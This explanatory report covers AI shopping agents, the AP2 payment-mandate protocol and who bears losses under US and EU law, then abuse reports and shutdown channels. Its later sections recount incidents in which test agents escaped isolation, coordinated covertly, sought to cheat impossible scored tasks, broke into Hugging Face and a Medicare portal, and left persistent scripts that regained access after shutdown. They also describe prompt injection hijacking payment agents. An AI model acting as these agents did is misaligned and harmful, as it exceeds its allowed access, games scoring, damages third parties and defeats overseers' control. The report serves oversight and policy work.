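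Agents have since become far better at using screens. OSWorld, a widely used test, gives an agent 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, such as correcting a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The agent looks at the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. A script then checks the state of the machine, for example whether the finished file contains the right numbers, rather than relying on the agent's own report. In 2024 the best model completed 12% of the tasks, compared with 72% for people. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test.

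The model may still be worse at using a computer than an experienced person. The human participants were students who had not seen the tasks or used the programs before, and their score comes from the original version of OSWorld. OpenAI also ran the model's test itself, and OSWorld doesn't try to keep agents out as a shop might. But in little more than a year, the difficulty that Chan and colleagues counted on has largely disappeared for routine tasks. Comet and Muse were shopping on Amazon without its help.

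Dedicated channels are still more convenient for agents, at least in shopping. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated online shops and had agents do the same product searches, price comparisons and purchases through different interfaces. Some agents browsed the pages, while others used MCP, a question-and-answer interface, or a searchable copy of the shops' content collected in advance.

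| Average per task | Browsing | The three other interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.67 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Time | 291 seconds | 50 to 62 seconds |
| Text processed by the model, in tokens (short pieces of words) | About 241,000 | 47,000 to 140,000 |

F1 combines the share of the right products that the agent found with the share of the products it returned that were right. The gain in accuracy is modest, and better models will probably shrink it. The savings in time and text are much larger. Browsing should become more efficient too, but an agent that has to load and interpret a page will usually do more work than one that receives a price and a date. The shops were built for the experiment and welcomed every agent, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would fare where the owner objects.

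Chan and colleagues were therefore right that agents would soon manage without dedicated channels, but it is still possible to steer agents towards them. Developers who pay for every token have a reason to use a website's channel if it is faster and does everything they need. They lose that reason if the website leaves half its products out of the channel or shuts their agent out altogether, as Amazon wanted to do with Comet.

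A business can also attach conditions to the action rather than to the visitor. The bakery could limit web form orders to fifty cakes for everybody and accept larger orders only by phone or through a channel that requires a verified business and a deposit. An agent might still order a birthday cake through the form without the owner knowing that it was an agent. But the events firm's agent would have to identify the firm to order 300 cakes, even if the bakery couldn't tell agents from people.

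## A purchase the user did not want: payment mandates and who bears the loss

The bakery lost its ingredients and a night's work because its customer was supposed to pay on collection. If an agent pays when it orders, the seller avoids most of that risk, but the agent may spend the buyer's money on something she didn't want. The loss could then fall on her, the shop, her bank or the company that provides the agent. In an August 2026 survey cited by ABC Money, 58% of respondents worried that an agent could buy the wrong item and 60% worried about overspending.

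When a person clicks "buy" on a shop's website, the shop and the bank treat the click as evidence that she wanted the item. A click by an agent is weaker evidence, because the agent may have misunderstood her or followed someone else's instructions. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) therefore adds a mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay for. Google proposed AP2 with PayPal and other companies in September 2025. According to the AP2 website, working groups at the FIDO Alliance will continue to develop the specification.

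### Roles and mandates

Suppose Anna, who lives in Ohio, asks the AI assistant on her phone to buy her running shoes for up to $120. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of making such a purchase among five roles.

| Role | Who might play it here | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Anna's assistant | Finds products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase |
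| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen in her digital wallet | Shows Anna what the agent wants permission to do and obtains her approval |
| Credential provider | The company behind the wallet | Checks the agent's permission and releases a payment token for the purchase |
| Merchant | A sports shop | Sets the price, signs the basket and checks that the agent may buy its contents |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that handles the shop's card payments | Checks that the token covers this purchase and takes the payment |

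One company can play several of these roles, and the card network may also check the payment. The trusted surface has to run on ordinary code, without a language model, because AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so the protocol is designed to limit what a hijacked agent can do with Anna's money.

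Anna gives her permission through two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what she is buying and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers how much she will pay, to whom and with which card, and goes to the wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Anna therefore doesn't have to reveal her budget to the shop or the contents of her basket to the wallet.

Either mandate can be closed, approving one particular basket or payment, or open, setting limits within which the agent may choose later. Many web pages still describe an earlier design. For example, Mehrotra (2025), in *Agent Payments Protocol*, explains PayPal's support for a "cart mandate" for users who are present at the purchase and an "intent mandate" for those who are not. Version 0.2 uses the closed and open forms instead.

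If Anna is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a list of the contents with the price.
2. The agent drafts closed Checkout and Payment Mandates. Both contain a fingerprint of the signed basket, so nobody can use them for a different one.
3. The wallet's confirmation screen shows Anna the details. She approves them with a face scan, and the wallet signs both mandates.
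4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet company, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the basket and passes the token to its payment processor.
6. The processor takes the payment and signs a receipt for it. The shop signs a receipt for the order.

The shop, wallet company or processor also has to return a signed receipt when it refuses a mandate, with a code for the reason.

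AP2's designers admit that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure, since Anna sees the final basket either way. Mandates matter more when she is absent. For example, she might want to buy the shoes only once a sale starts, which could be at three in the morning. In that case, the agent gives her its interpretation of her request and drafts open mandates, which she approves on the same screen. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the sale starts, the agent fills a basket, signs closed mandates with its private key and presents them with the open ones. Whoever receives them checks that the agent has stayed within Anna's limits.

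Version 0.2 has no way to limit a purchase to "running shoes" as a category. A Checkout Mandate can name the permitted shops and list acceptable products by their identifiers, so the agent has to turn Anna's request into a list. If it leaves the list out, it may buy anything the permitted shops sell for up to $120. Suppose that Anna's agent does draw up a list and that she approves these limits:

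| Mandate | Limit | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | One pair, chosen from six named models in her size | The shop |
| Checkout | From either of two named shops | The shop |
| Payment | No more than $120 | The wallet company and, if it takes part, the card network |
| Payment | To either of the same two shops | The wallet company and, if it takes part, the card network |
| Payment | With one particular credit card | The wallet company and, if it takes part, the card network |

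The agent could still buy two pairs if it used the open mandates at both shops at once. AP2 forbids the agent from using them at the second shop until the first has refused, but leaves the agent's own software to enforce the rule. Wallet companies and card networks may reject duplicates but don't have to. Mandates also work only if the shop supports them. UCP, a shopping protocol designed to work with AP2, requires a shop to reject a checkout without a mandate only when both the shop and the agent's platform have declared support for mandates.

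### Three pairs of shoes

In the first case, a model on Anna's list now costs $135, which is above her $120 cap. The agent signs closed mandates anyway, perhaps because a hidden instruction on a web page gave it a different limit. The shop has no reason to refuse because it sees only the Checkout Mandate, and the pair is on the list. The cap is in the Payment Mandate, so the wallet company must refuse. It returns a receipt with an error code and no payment token, without which the agent can't pay. The agent can still ask Anna to approve $135 herself.

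If the wallet company let the payment through by mistake, the signed mandates would show a cap of $120 and a charge of $135. Anna would have good evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority and that the wallet company should have stopped the payment. But the mandates prove only which cap she approved. If the agent had drafted a cap of $150 and she had approved it without looking, a charge of $135 would pass every check.

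In the second case, the agent buys a pair of trail shoes with deep treads for $118, although Anna runs on pavements. But the model is on the list, the shop is one of the two she approved, and the price is below the cap. Anyone who checks the mandates and receipts can establish that the wallet signed this list as one she had approved, that the shop offered this pair at this price, and that the agent accepted the offer.

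The mandates don't record what Anna said to her agent, so they can't show whether she mentioned pavements. They also can't show whether she read the six model names, whether she could have told from the names that one was a trail shoe, or why the agent preferred it to the other five. The specification doesn't prescribe how the agent should work out what the user wants. To find out who made the mistake, an investigator would need Anna's conversation with the agent. The agent's provider probably has it, but the provider would also be at fault if the agent had misunderstood her.

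Anna may simply be able to return the purchase. The sample basket in AP2's documentation includes a 30-day return policy, and if the shop offers the same, she loses only her time and perhaps the postage. But a return policy doesn't help with everything an agent might buy. A lawyers' article on Mondaq gives the example of a flight booking that meets all the user's criteria but leaves one hour between connecting flights, during which the passenger must clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that she had implicitly required a ticket she could use.

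In the third case, Anna asks for a "really nice" pair for up to $120. A company can define new kinds of limits for mandates, but it has to supply an exact procedure for checking each one, and nobody has such a procedure for niceness. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a recipient to treat any limit it doesn't recognise as unmet. The recipient can respond with an error so that Anna has to approve the final basket herself. The agent could instead choose six pairs that it considers really nice and ask her to approve the list. The purchase would then pass every check, but the signed list would record the agent's interpretation of "really nice" and again omit her own words.

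### Who pays under US law

Anna's rights against her bank depend on how she paid. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and other electronic payments from consumers' accounts. It treats a payment as unauthorised if someone without actual authority initiates it and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50.

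If the consumer gave someone her card or login details, this protection doesn't cover that person's payments until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable even if a relative or colleague goes beyond what she allowed. An article on Mondaq applies the same reasoning to AI agents. On that reasoning, if Anna typed her debit card number into the assistant and told it to stay under $120, she would be unable to recover a $135 charge from the bank.

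A mandate might improve her position. If the bank or someone acting for it received the mandate, she could argue that the signed spending cap was advance notice of which payments she had not authorised. But the exception is for consumers who withdraw a person's permission to make payments, and it isn't clear that setting a spending limit counts as withdrawing it.

Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act and limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone has permission to act. An agent given a card would often have apparent authority, even for a $135 purchase. A mandate should help Anna more here than under Regulation E, because a card issuer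 that has received her signed cap can hardly claim to have believed that the agent was allowed to exceed it.

The $118 trail shoes raise a different problem, because the agent had actual authority to buy them. Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that she or her "designee" didn't accept, or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. She must notify the issuer in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The official commentary excludes disputes about the quality of goods she has accepted. Anna should lose a dispute under this rule, since the shop sent the pair in the signed basket. Cardholders can also raise some claims against a shop with the card issuer, for instance that the goods were faulty, but that doesn't help Anna because the shop did nothing wrong.

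In practice the shop may still pay. When an issuer upholds a dispute, it credits the cardholder and usually recovers the money from the shop through a chargeback, a reversal of the payment under the card network's rules. According to a Mondaq article, some customers who merely dislike what an agent chose will claim that they never accepted the purchase or that it didn't arrive as agreed. A shop with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose its payment processor. Large shops can use contracts to shift the risk of disputes over an agent's authority to the agent's provider, but small shops are less likely to have the bargaining power. Disputes are already common without agents. Mastercard and Ethoca, quoted in Musat (2026), put the number of disputes worldwide at nearly 261 million in 2025 and 324 million by 2028.

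Shops will also have less evidence to contest disputes. Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, points out that when an agent places the order, shops lose data on the customer's keystrokes, device and location, which helps them detect fraud and later prove that the customer was involved. He adds that nobody has settled whether a shop need only show that it delivered the order as advertised or must show that the consumer allowed the agent to buy the item.

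Companies have fewer protections than consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in much the same form, governs transfers that a business instructs its bank to make. The bank and the business can agree on a security procedure, such as checking a digital signature. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss from a payment it never authorised. The business can avoid that loss by proving that the culprit didn't get in through its staff or systems. If a hidden instruction made the events firm's agent send $11,800 to a fraudster, the bank would find a valid signature, and the firm would struggle to prove this because the attack worked through its own agent.

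None of these rules determines whether the agent's provider owes the user anything. According to an article on Mondaq, that depends on the contract and on general legal principles, applied to what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Few consumers would sue over $118, so in practice their options are to return the goods, dispute the charge or accept the loss.

### The European rules

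In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with their bank or other payment provider. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a thief used a lost or stolen card, the payer may have to bear up to €50, or more if they were grossly negligent. The provider's record that someone used the card or login does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. A mandate would be a more detailed record, but a court might still ask whether the payer understood what they were approving.

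Open mandates are also hard to reconcile with the directive's security rules. When a payer initiates an online payment, their approval must generally be linked to a specific amount and recipient. Anna's open mandate specifies neither, because it allows any price up to the cap and either of two shops. Card payments that the shop initiates under an earlier agreement follow somewhat different rules. The payer can claim a refund within eight weeks if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A customer who approved a cap of €120 would find it hard to argue that a charge of €118 was unexpectedly high.

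European sales law is more useful to a buyer who dislikes the shoes. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, consumers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the postage. The buyer could therefore return the shoes whether or not the agent had made a mistake. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases. The European right has exceptions, including custom-made goods and hotel bookings for specific dates, and it does not cover passenger transport, so it wouldn't help with the flight either.

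### What the card networks offer

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, Mondaq, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. According to its summary, a company that lets users order through an agent must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, apply spending controls that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records of each transaction. These duties fall on the company best placed to prevent an agent's mistakes. If it meets them, it will probably avoid fines from Visa, but a customer can still sue it for exceeding her instructions. Visa also runs a programme in which banks can test agent payments with live cards and real shops.

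Mastercard has tried to provide better evidence of what the consumer authorised. In March 2026 it introduced Verifiable Intent, an open technical framework developed with Google that works alongside AP2. According to the FIDO Alliance, the framework creates a tamper-resistant record linking the consumer's verified identity, her instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. The consumer confirms her intent with a biometric check before the agent can complete a purchase. According to The Paypers, each party sees only the part of the record it needs, for instance to resolve a dispute. Mastercard calls the record "a shared source of truth" and planned to build it into its agent payment service.

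The record would help in the case of the trail shoes if it kept Anna's own words, because it could show that she had mentioned pavements. It would add little to the mandates if it kept only the limits that the agent drafted. Greenwood notes that shops would have no such record for purchases that involve neither Google nor Mastercard.

American Express has gone further and offered to cover some losses. It announced Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026 and, Payments Dive reports, claims to be the first among its peers to offer this. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection will apply to US credit cards it issues. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent it the "authenticated purchase intent", a record of what the customer approved. If the agent then departs from that intent, the customer can claim the full price and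 other reasonable charges resulting from the error, but must first try to return the purchase where possible. American Express may reject claims when the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

For Anna's purchases, this protection covers less than its name suggests. The $135 charge would qualify, but it should never go through if the payment checks work. The $118 pair would probably not qualify, because it matches everything she approved, and the terms expressly mention a claim over the "really nice" pair as one that may fail. The protection would be more useful for mistakes that a check of price and shop might miss. For instance, if the approved intent specified size 9 and the agent bought size 8, Anna could claim for any loss that remained after she tried to return the pair.

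American Express also told Musat that it would protect shops from chargebacks when an agent makes a mistake within an authenticated transaction. It would treat a purchase by a hijacked agent as fraud. The company can offer this more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it often issues the card, runs the network and handles the shop's payments itself. The published terms don't cover whether it would recover its costs from the agent's provider.

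Customers couldn't yet rely on any of this in October 2026. On 13 October American Express published Intent Intelligence, its framework for recording and authenticating what a customer wants. The customer approves limits, such as a shop and a budget, and the agent receives a token that it must use to obtain payment details. ABC Money reports that the framework had no live integrations and that American Express had still not published the full terms of its protection.

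### Evidence and liability

According to its documentation, AP2 is meant to provide supporting evidence that helps payment networks decide who is accountable. Supporters of mandates have made larger claims, such as Mehrotra's that they give shops "dispute-grade evidence" and give consumers "confidence that liability never shifts unfairly". The AP2 specification explains how to verify mandates and receipts in a dispute, but not how to decide the dispute, how long the parties must keep the records or how to retrieve them.

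The cautious version is right, though good evidence will sometimes settle a dispute in practice, as when the parties disagree about a fact that the mandate records. If Anna bought the shoes herself and later denied it, a mandate signed after her face scan would make her denial hard to believe. If a fraudster's agent used her card number at a shop that requires mandates, it would have no valid mandate to present. If a payment exceeded her cap, the mandate would show what the cap was.

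The trail shoes case is different because everyone can agree about the mandate and still disagree about who should pay, since a signature doesn't determine how to divide the loss. A second lawyers' article on Mondaq discusses a similar purchase, in which a consumer asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair she would never have chosen. The lawyers conclude that whether the agent followed her instructions may depend on the payment method, the authority she gave it and the facts.

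Without such a rule, mandates may shift losses towards consumers. Today a shop with weak evidence may lose a dispute with a customer who dislikes what her agent bought. With a signed mandate, the shop can show that she approved the purchase. This is partly fair, because honest shops shouldn't have to refund customers who lie or change their minds. But Anna didn't change her mind. She approved a list that her agent had drafted and had little chance of noticing the mistake in it, especially if she receives many such requests.

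AP2 allows the signature to be either Anna's or that of her agent's provider. In the first arrangement, she holds a credential from an issuer, such as a bank, that the shop and wallet company trust, and the trusted surface uses it to sign. In the second, the provider shows her the request on its own screen and signs with its own key. This is easier to set up because she needs no credential. But if she later denies approving the list, the main evidence against her is a statement by the company whose agent may have made the mistake.

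A chargeback can't take money from the agent's provider, because it only moves money between the cardholder's side and the shop's. Either Anna or the shop pays for the trail shoes, though neither of them chose the wrong pair. She could legally pursue the provider, but she won't for $118. Card networks could make the provider pay when its records show that the agent misunderstood the user. They reassigned losses when they introduced chip cards, and Visa already requires providers to register and keep records. A network would still need access to the conversation and a way to handle vague requests, such as "something really nice".

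## Stopping an agent that someone else runs: abuse reports and shutdown requests

A spending cap limits what an agent can pay, but it doesn't stop the agent from repeatedly placing orders payable on collection, posting lies about someone or breaking into a server. The injured party then needs to reach a person who can switch the agent off. The bakery wrote to the email address on the order, but the agent replied instead of a person.

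Two incidents in 2026 tested how well large organisations with their own security teams get such messages to each other. In one, Hugging Face knew that agents were attacking it but not whose they were. In the other, OpenAI was the first to find out that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal, and it took four weeks to tell the agency that ran the portal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

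In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and kept the agents in closed environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were looking for clues about the scoring so that they could cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and they examined the records at OpenAI's offices.

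OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call said there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents overloaded a server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Outsiders could not have asked OpenAI to stop the agents at this stage because they did not know about them.

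Hugging Face had its first hint on 10 July, when agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets. Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face turned some of them away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Websites routinely block bots, so this was weak evidence of an attack. At 04:35 UTC the next morning, a Saturday, an agent uploaded a rigged dataset. Three minutes later, one of Hugging Face's servers opened it and disclosed the server's passwords and keys. By 16:07 the agents were running commands there, and within another 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

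Most of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended the runs, but they did not establish which. On 13 July Hugging Face revoked the credentials that the remaining agents were using. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have the agents shut out of a customer's sandbox that they had used as a launchpad. This was the closest the episode came to a shutdown request, and Hugging Face could make it because it knew which company hosted the sandbox. Modal says that its own platform was not breached and that the customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts at four outside services. Services like these can close the affected accounts, but only after someone tells them about the intrusion.

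Hugging Face had plenty of evidence by then. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The commercial models that Hugging Face first used to analyse the logs refused to process the attack commands, so it switched to a model that it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company still did not know which model was behind the attack. It had reported the matter to law enforcement but had not identified an operator it could contact.

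OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this to 16 July. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents again. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had taken them, and its own investigation of the same incident had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

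OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face noticed the server's name. If Hugging Face had noticed it by 13 July, and OpenAI had published an urgent contact for that server, an abuse report could have reached OpenAI a week earlier. That would have been too late to prevent most of the damage to Hugging Face. It would have helped OpenAI more, because agents were still taking over parts of OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

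### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident began with an agent whose task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. On 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server and opened internal files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

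| Australian date, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI has recorded the incident internally, after a review of past runs. | 54 |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia. | 83 |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Security staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox. | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin to confirm that the flaw is real. | 87 |
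| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident. | 92 |

Services Australia could not have asked anyone to stop the agent, because it had not noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By August the agent's activity had already ended, but the agency still needed the notice for other reasons, such as closing the flaw and finding out what the agent had seen, and only OpenAI could send it.

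The email notice went to an address for security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Further down, it said that the model had read parts of internal files and created a test file on the server. The agency's staff handled it as a tip and began checking whether the flaw existed. They might have moved faster if the first line had said that OpenAI's agent had broken into the portal in June. The notice also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that it had viewed some. If the later account is right, those credentials needed replacing in June.

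At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before it wrote to anyone. He now thought it better to inform people early, even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notice in future. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

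The Australian government is considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one. A reporting duty would have helped Services Australia, because OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it wrote. It would have done little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to that attack until 20 July. Hugging Face needed a way to report the attack to OpenAI.

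### Channels that already exist

The oldest channel is the abuse mailbox. A convention from 1997 reserves the address "abuse@" at every domain for complaints about its users, and public registries list an abuse contact for most IP addresses. The bakery could look up the IP address that the cake order came from and write to the cloud company that owns it. To identify the customer, the company would need the IP address and the exact time of the order, because many customers may use the same address in a day. It could then forward the complaint to the customer or suspend the account. The convention has no rules on who must read the mailbox or how soon.

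Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, have firmer duties. Their contracts with ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, require them to publish an abuse contact. They must review well-founded reports of illegal activity from the police and similar bodies within 24 hours. Since April 2024 they must also act promptly on well-evidenced reports of phishing, malware and a few other technical abuses. This last duty does not cover harms such as unwanted cake orders, and an agent can do a lot of damage without owning a domain.

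How quickly a report works depends heavily on who is asking. In 2008, the computer scientists Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton compared how long several kinds of illegal website stayed online. Fake bank sites lasted two to four days on average, while sites with child sexual abuse images lasted about a month, although they are illegal almost everywhere. The banks paid specialist firms to chase each host directly, but the hotlines for child abuse images usually passed foreign cases to the police in the country concerned. Moore and Clayton concluded that the motivation of whoever asks for removal mattered more than the legal penalties. The bakery has the motivation but can't afford to hire such a firm.

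A 1998 US law gives copyright owners a channel with legal force. The owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy, with contact details and a statement of good faith. A host that removes the copy promptly is protected from liability for its user's infringement. The user can send a counter-notice, after which the host restores the material in 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. Hosts therefore answer these notices, but they risk more by refusing a valid notice than by accepting an invalid one. In a 2016 study, Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined a sample from 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that was plainly not the work in question, and 28% were of questionable validity.

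Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, security researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker privately and allow time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing it. This worked well between OpenAI and JFrog, the maker of the package server that the agents had broken into. OpenAI reported the flaw on 6 July, one day after its staff discovered the break-in. But the procedure is meant for flaws and is less suited to stopping an agent, which keeps acting while its operator reads the report. The Medicare email also shows how a report of an intrusion can get lost among tips about flaws.

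Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic accept public reports of harmful output and of security problems in their own products. But a victim has to know which developer to contact, and Hugging Face would have had to contact them all. The staff who received its report would probably have looked for a customer, but these agents were part of an internal test. Planted markers would have helped only if OpenAI had searched its test runs as well as its customers' accounts.

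### What a shutdown channel has to specify

None of these channels was designed to stop an agent in the middle of a task. A channel designed for that would need rules on at least six points. The rules below are one possible set, assembled from parts of the existing channels.

| Point | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Where to send the request | To an address that comes with the agent's ID or signature, and that people on duty read |
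| Who may send it | Anyone, to stop an agent's dealings with themselves; recognised bodies, to stop it altogether |
| What proof it needs | The agent's ID or IP address, the exact times, what the agent did, and proof that the sender controls the affected account or domain |
| How fast the answer must come | Within 30 minutes for a break-in under way; within a working day for a disputed order |
| Whether the agent is paused or ended | A pause at first, with its memory and logs kept; an end only after a person has reviewed the case |
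| How to appeal | The operator learns the reason at once, and the pause lapses unless a reviewer confirms it |

A narrow stop, rather than a full one, would settle many cases. The bakery mainly wants the events firm's agents to leave it alone. It could prove that it controls its domain and email address, much as it does to obtain a web certificate, and the platform that runs the agents could then block them from contacting it. Nobody would have to decide who was right in the dispute over the cakes. A rival would have to take over the bakery's domain or mailbox to abuse the rule, and a bakery that made a false request would lose only its own customers. Bulk emailers already have to honour unsubscribe requests on much the same basis.

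A narrow stop fails when an agent harms someone without interacting with them directly. Shambaugh could have barred MJ Rathbun from contacting matplotlib, but the agent could still have published posts about him. A full stop affects everyone who relies on the agent, so it needs stronger evidence than a narrow one.

The time limits have to reflect how fast agents work. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to find OpenAI's email, which is not unusual for a public inbox. If someone had sent Hugging Face's first warning to such an inbox at 04:38 on 11 July, staff would have read it on the afternoon of 12 July, after the agents had gained administrator access. Even the 24 hours that registrars have for police reports would have been too long.

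OpenAI has since adopted a much faster rule for alerts from its own monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. It claims that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though no outsider has tested this. Pausing an internal test by mistake does little more than delay OpenAI's own work, but a platform that applied the same rule to its customers' agents would be stopping other people's work.

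Pausing an agent is usually safer than ending it. An agent that stops halfway through a booking may have paid for the flight but not the hotel, and someone will need its memory to sort this out. Ending an agent can also destroy evidence. Many of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read had gaps, partly because resetting the agents' environments had wiped recent activity.

Shutting down an agent also doesn't always stop what it started. The agents left a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. A shutdown request therefore has to cover an agent's copies, its scheduled jobs and any credentials it has created. Even a willing operator can take a while to deal with all of these. OpenAI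 stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, but found and shut down another version from the same model family on 29 July.

### False reports and reports written by agents

A fast channel will stop some harmless agents, and how many it should risk stopping depends on the cost of a pause compared with the cost of the harm. Suppose a harmful agent costs its victim £400 an hour, while pausing a harmless one costs its operator £20 an hour. If p is the chance that a report is genuine, pausing is worthwhile when p × £400 is more than (1 − p) × £20, so p must be above about 5%. On these figures, the platform should pause an agent even if 18 out of 19 reports are wrong. If the agent schedules deliveries to hospitals and a pause costs £2,000 an hour, p must be above 83% for the same £400 harm.

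The chance that an abuse report is genuine also depends on how much evidence a platform requires before it pauses an agent. Once people learn that weak evidence is enough, some will file false reports against their competitors' agents at busy times. The share of genuine reports then falls, and a threshold that made sense at first may later do more harm than good.

Agents make this worse because they can write reports as well as cause them. Chan and colleagues sensibly include agents among those who could report an incident. The bakery's ordering software could detect a second suspicious order and send the exact time, IP address and signature within seconds, even while the owner was asleep. But if each report takes half an hour to review, ten people can handle only 160 in an eight-hour day, and one agent could send that many within minutes.

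The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have already had this experience. They used to pay people who reported security flaws. In 2025 fewer than one in twenty reports described a real flaw, and language models had evidently written many of the others. The maintainers stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

Proof of identity helps because it lets a platform keep a record of each sender's past reports. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must similarly give priority to notices of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved, and must temporarily stop processing notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones. A small deposit, returned if the report was reasonable, would also deter floods of reports. But each of these measures favours those who report often over the bakery,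 which may need the channel once in ten years. The narrow stop also helps here because it requires proof of control over a domain or mailbox but no reputation.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran into the same problem among themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had developed conventions such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to keep one another from interfering with shared work. After some received messages from impostors, the agents devised a way to sign messages cryptographically.

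### Ways to stop an agent

A shutdown request is useful only if the recipient can stop the agent. Several parties have some way to do this, but not all of their methods work on an agent that runs on its operator's own computer.

| Means | Who can use it | Does it reach an agent on the operator's own machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a credential | The service that the agent is using | Yes, but only at that service |
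| Suspending a hosting account | The cloud company | No |
| Suspending a model account | The model's vendor | Yes, if the agent relies on that vendor's model |
| Closing an agent channel | The website or service | Yes, unless the agent switches to the pages for people |
| Tripping a circuit breaker | All the services that take part | Yes, wherever those services recognise it as an agent |
| Ending the program | The operator | Yes |

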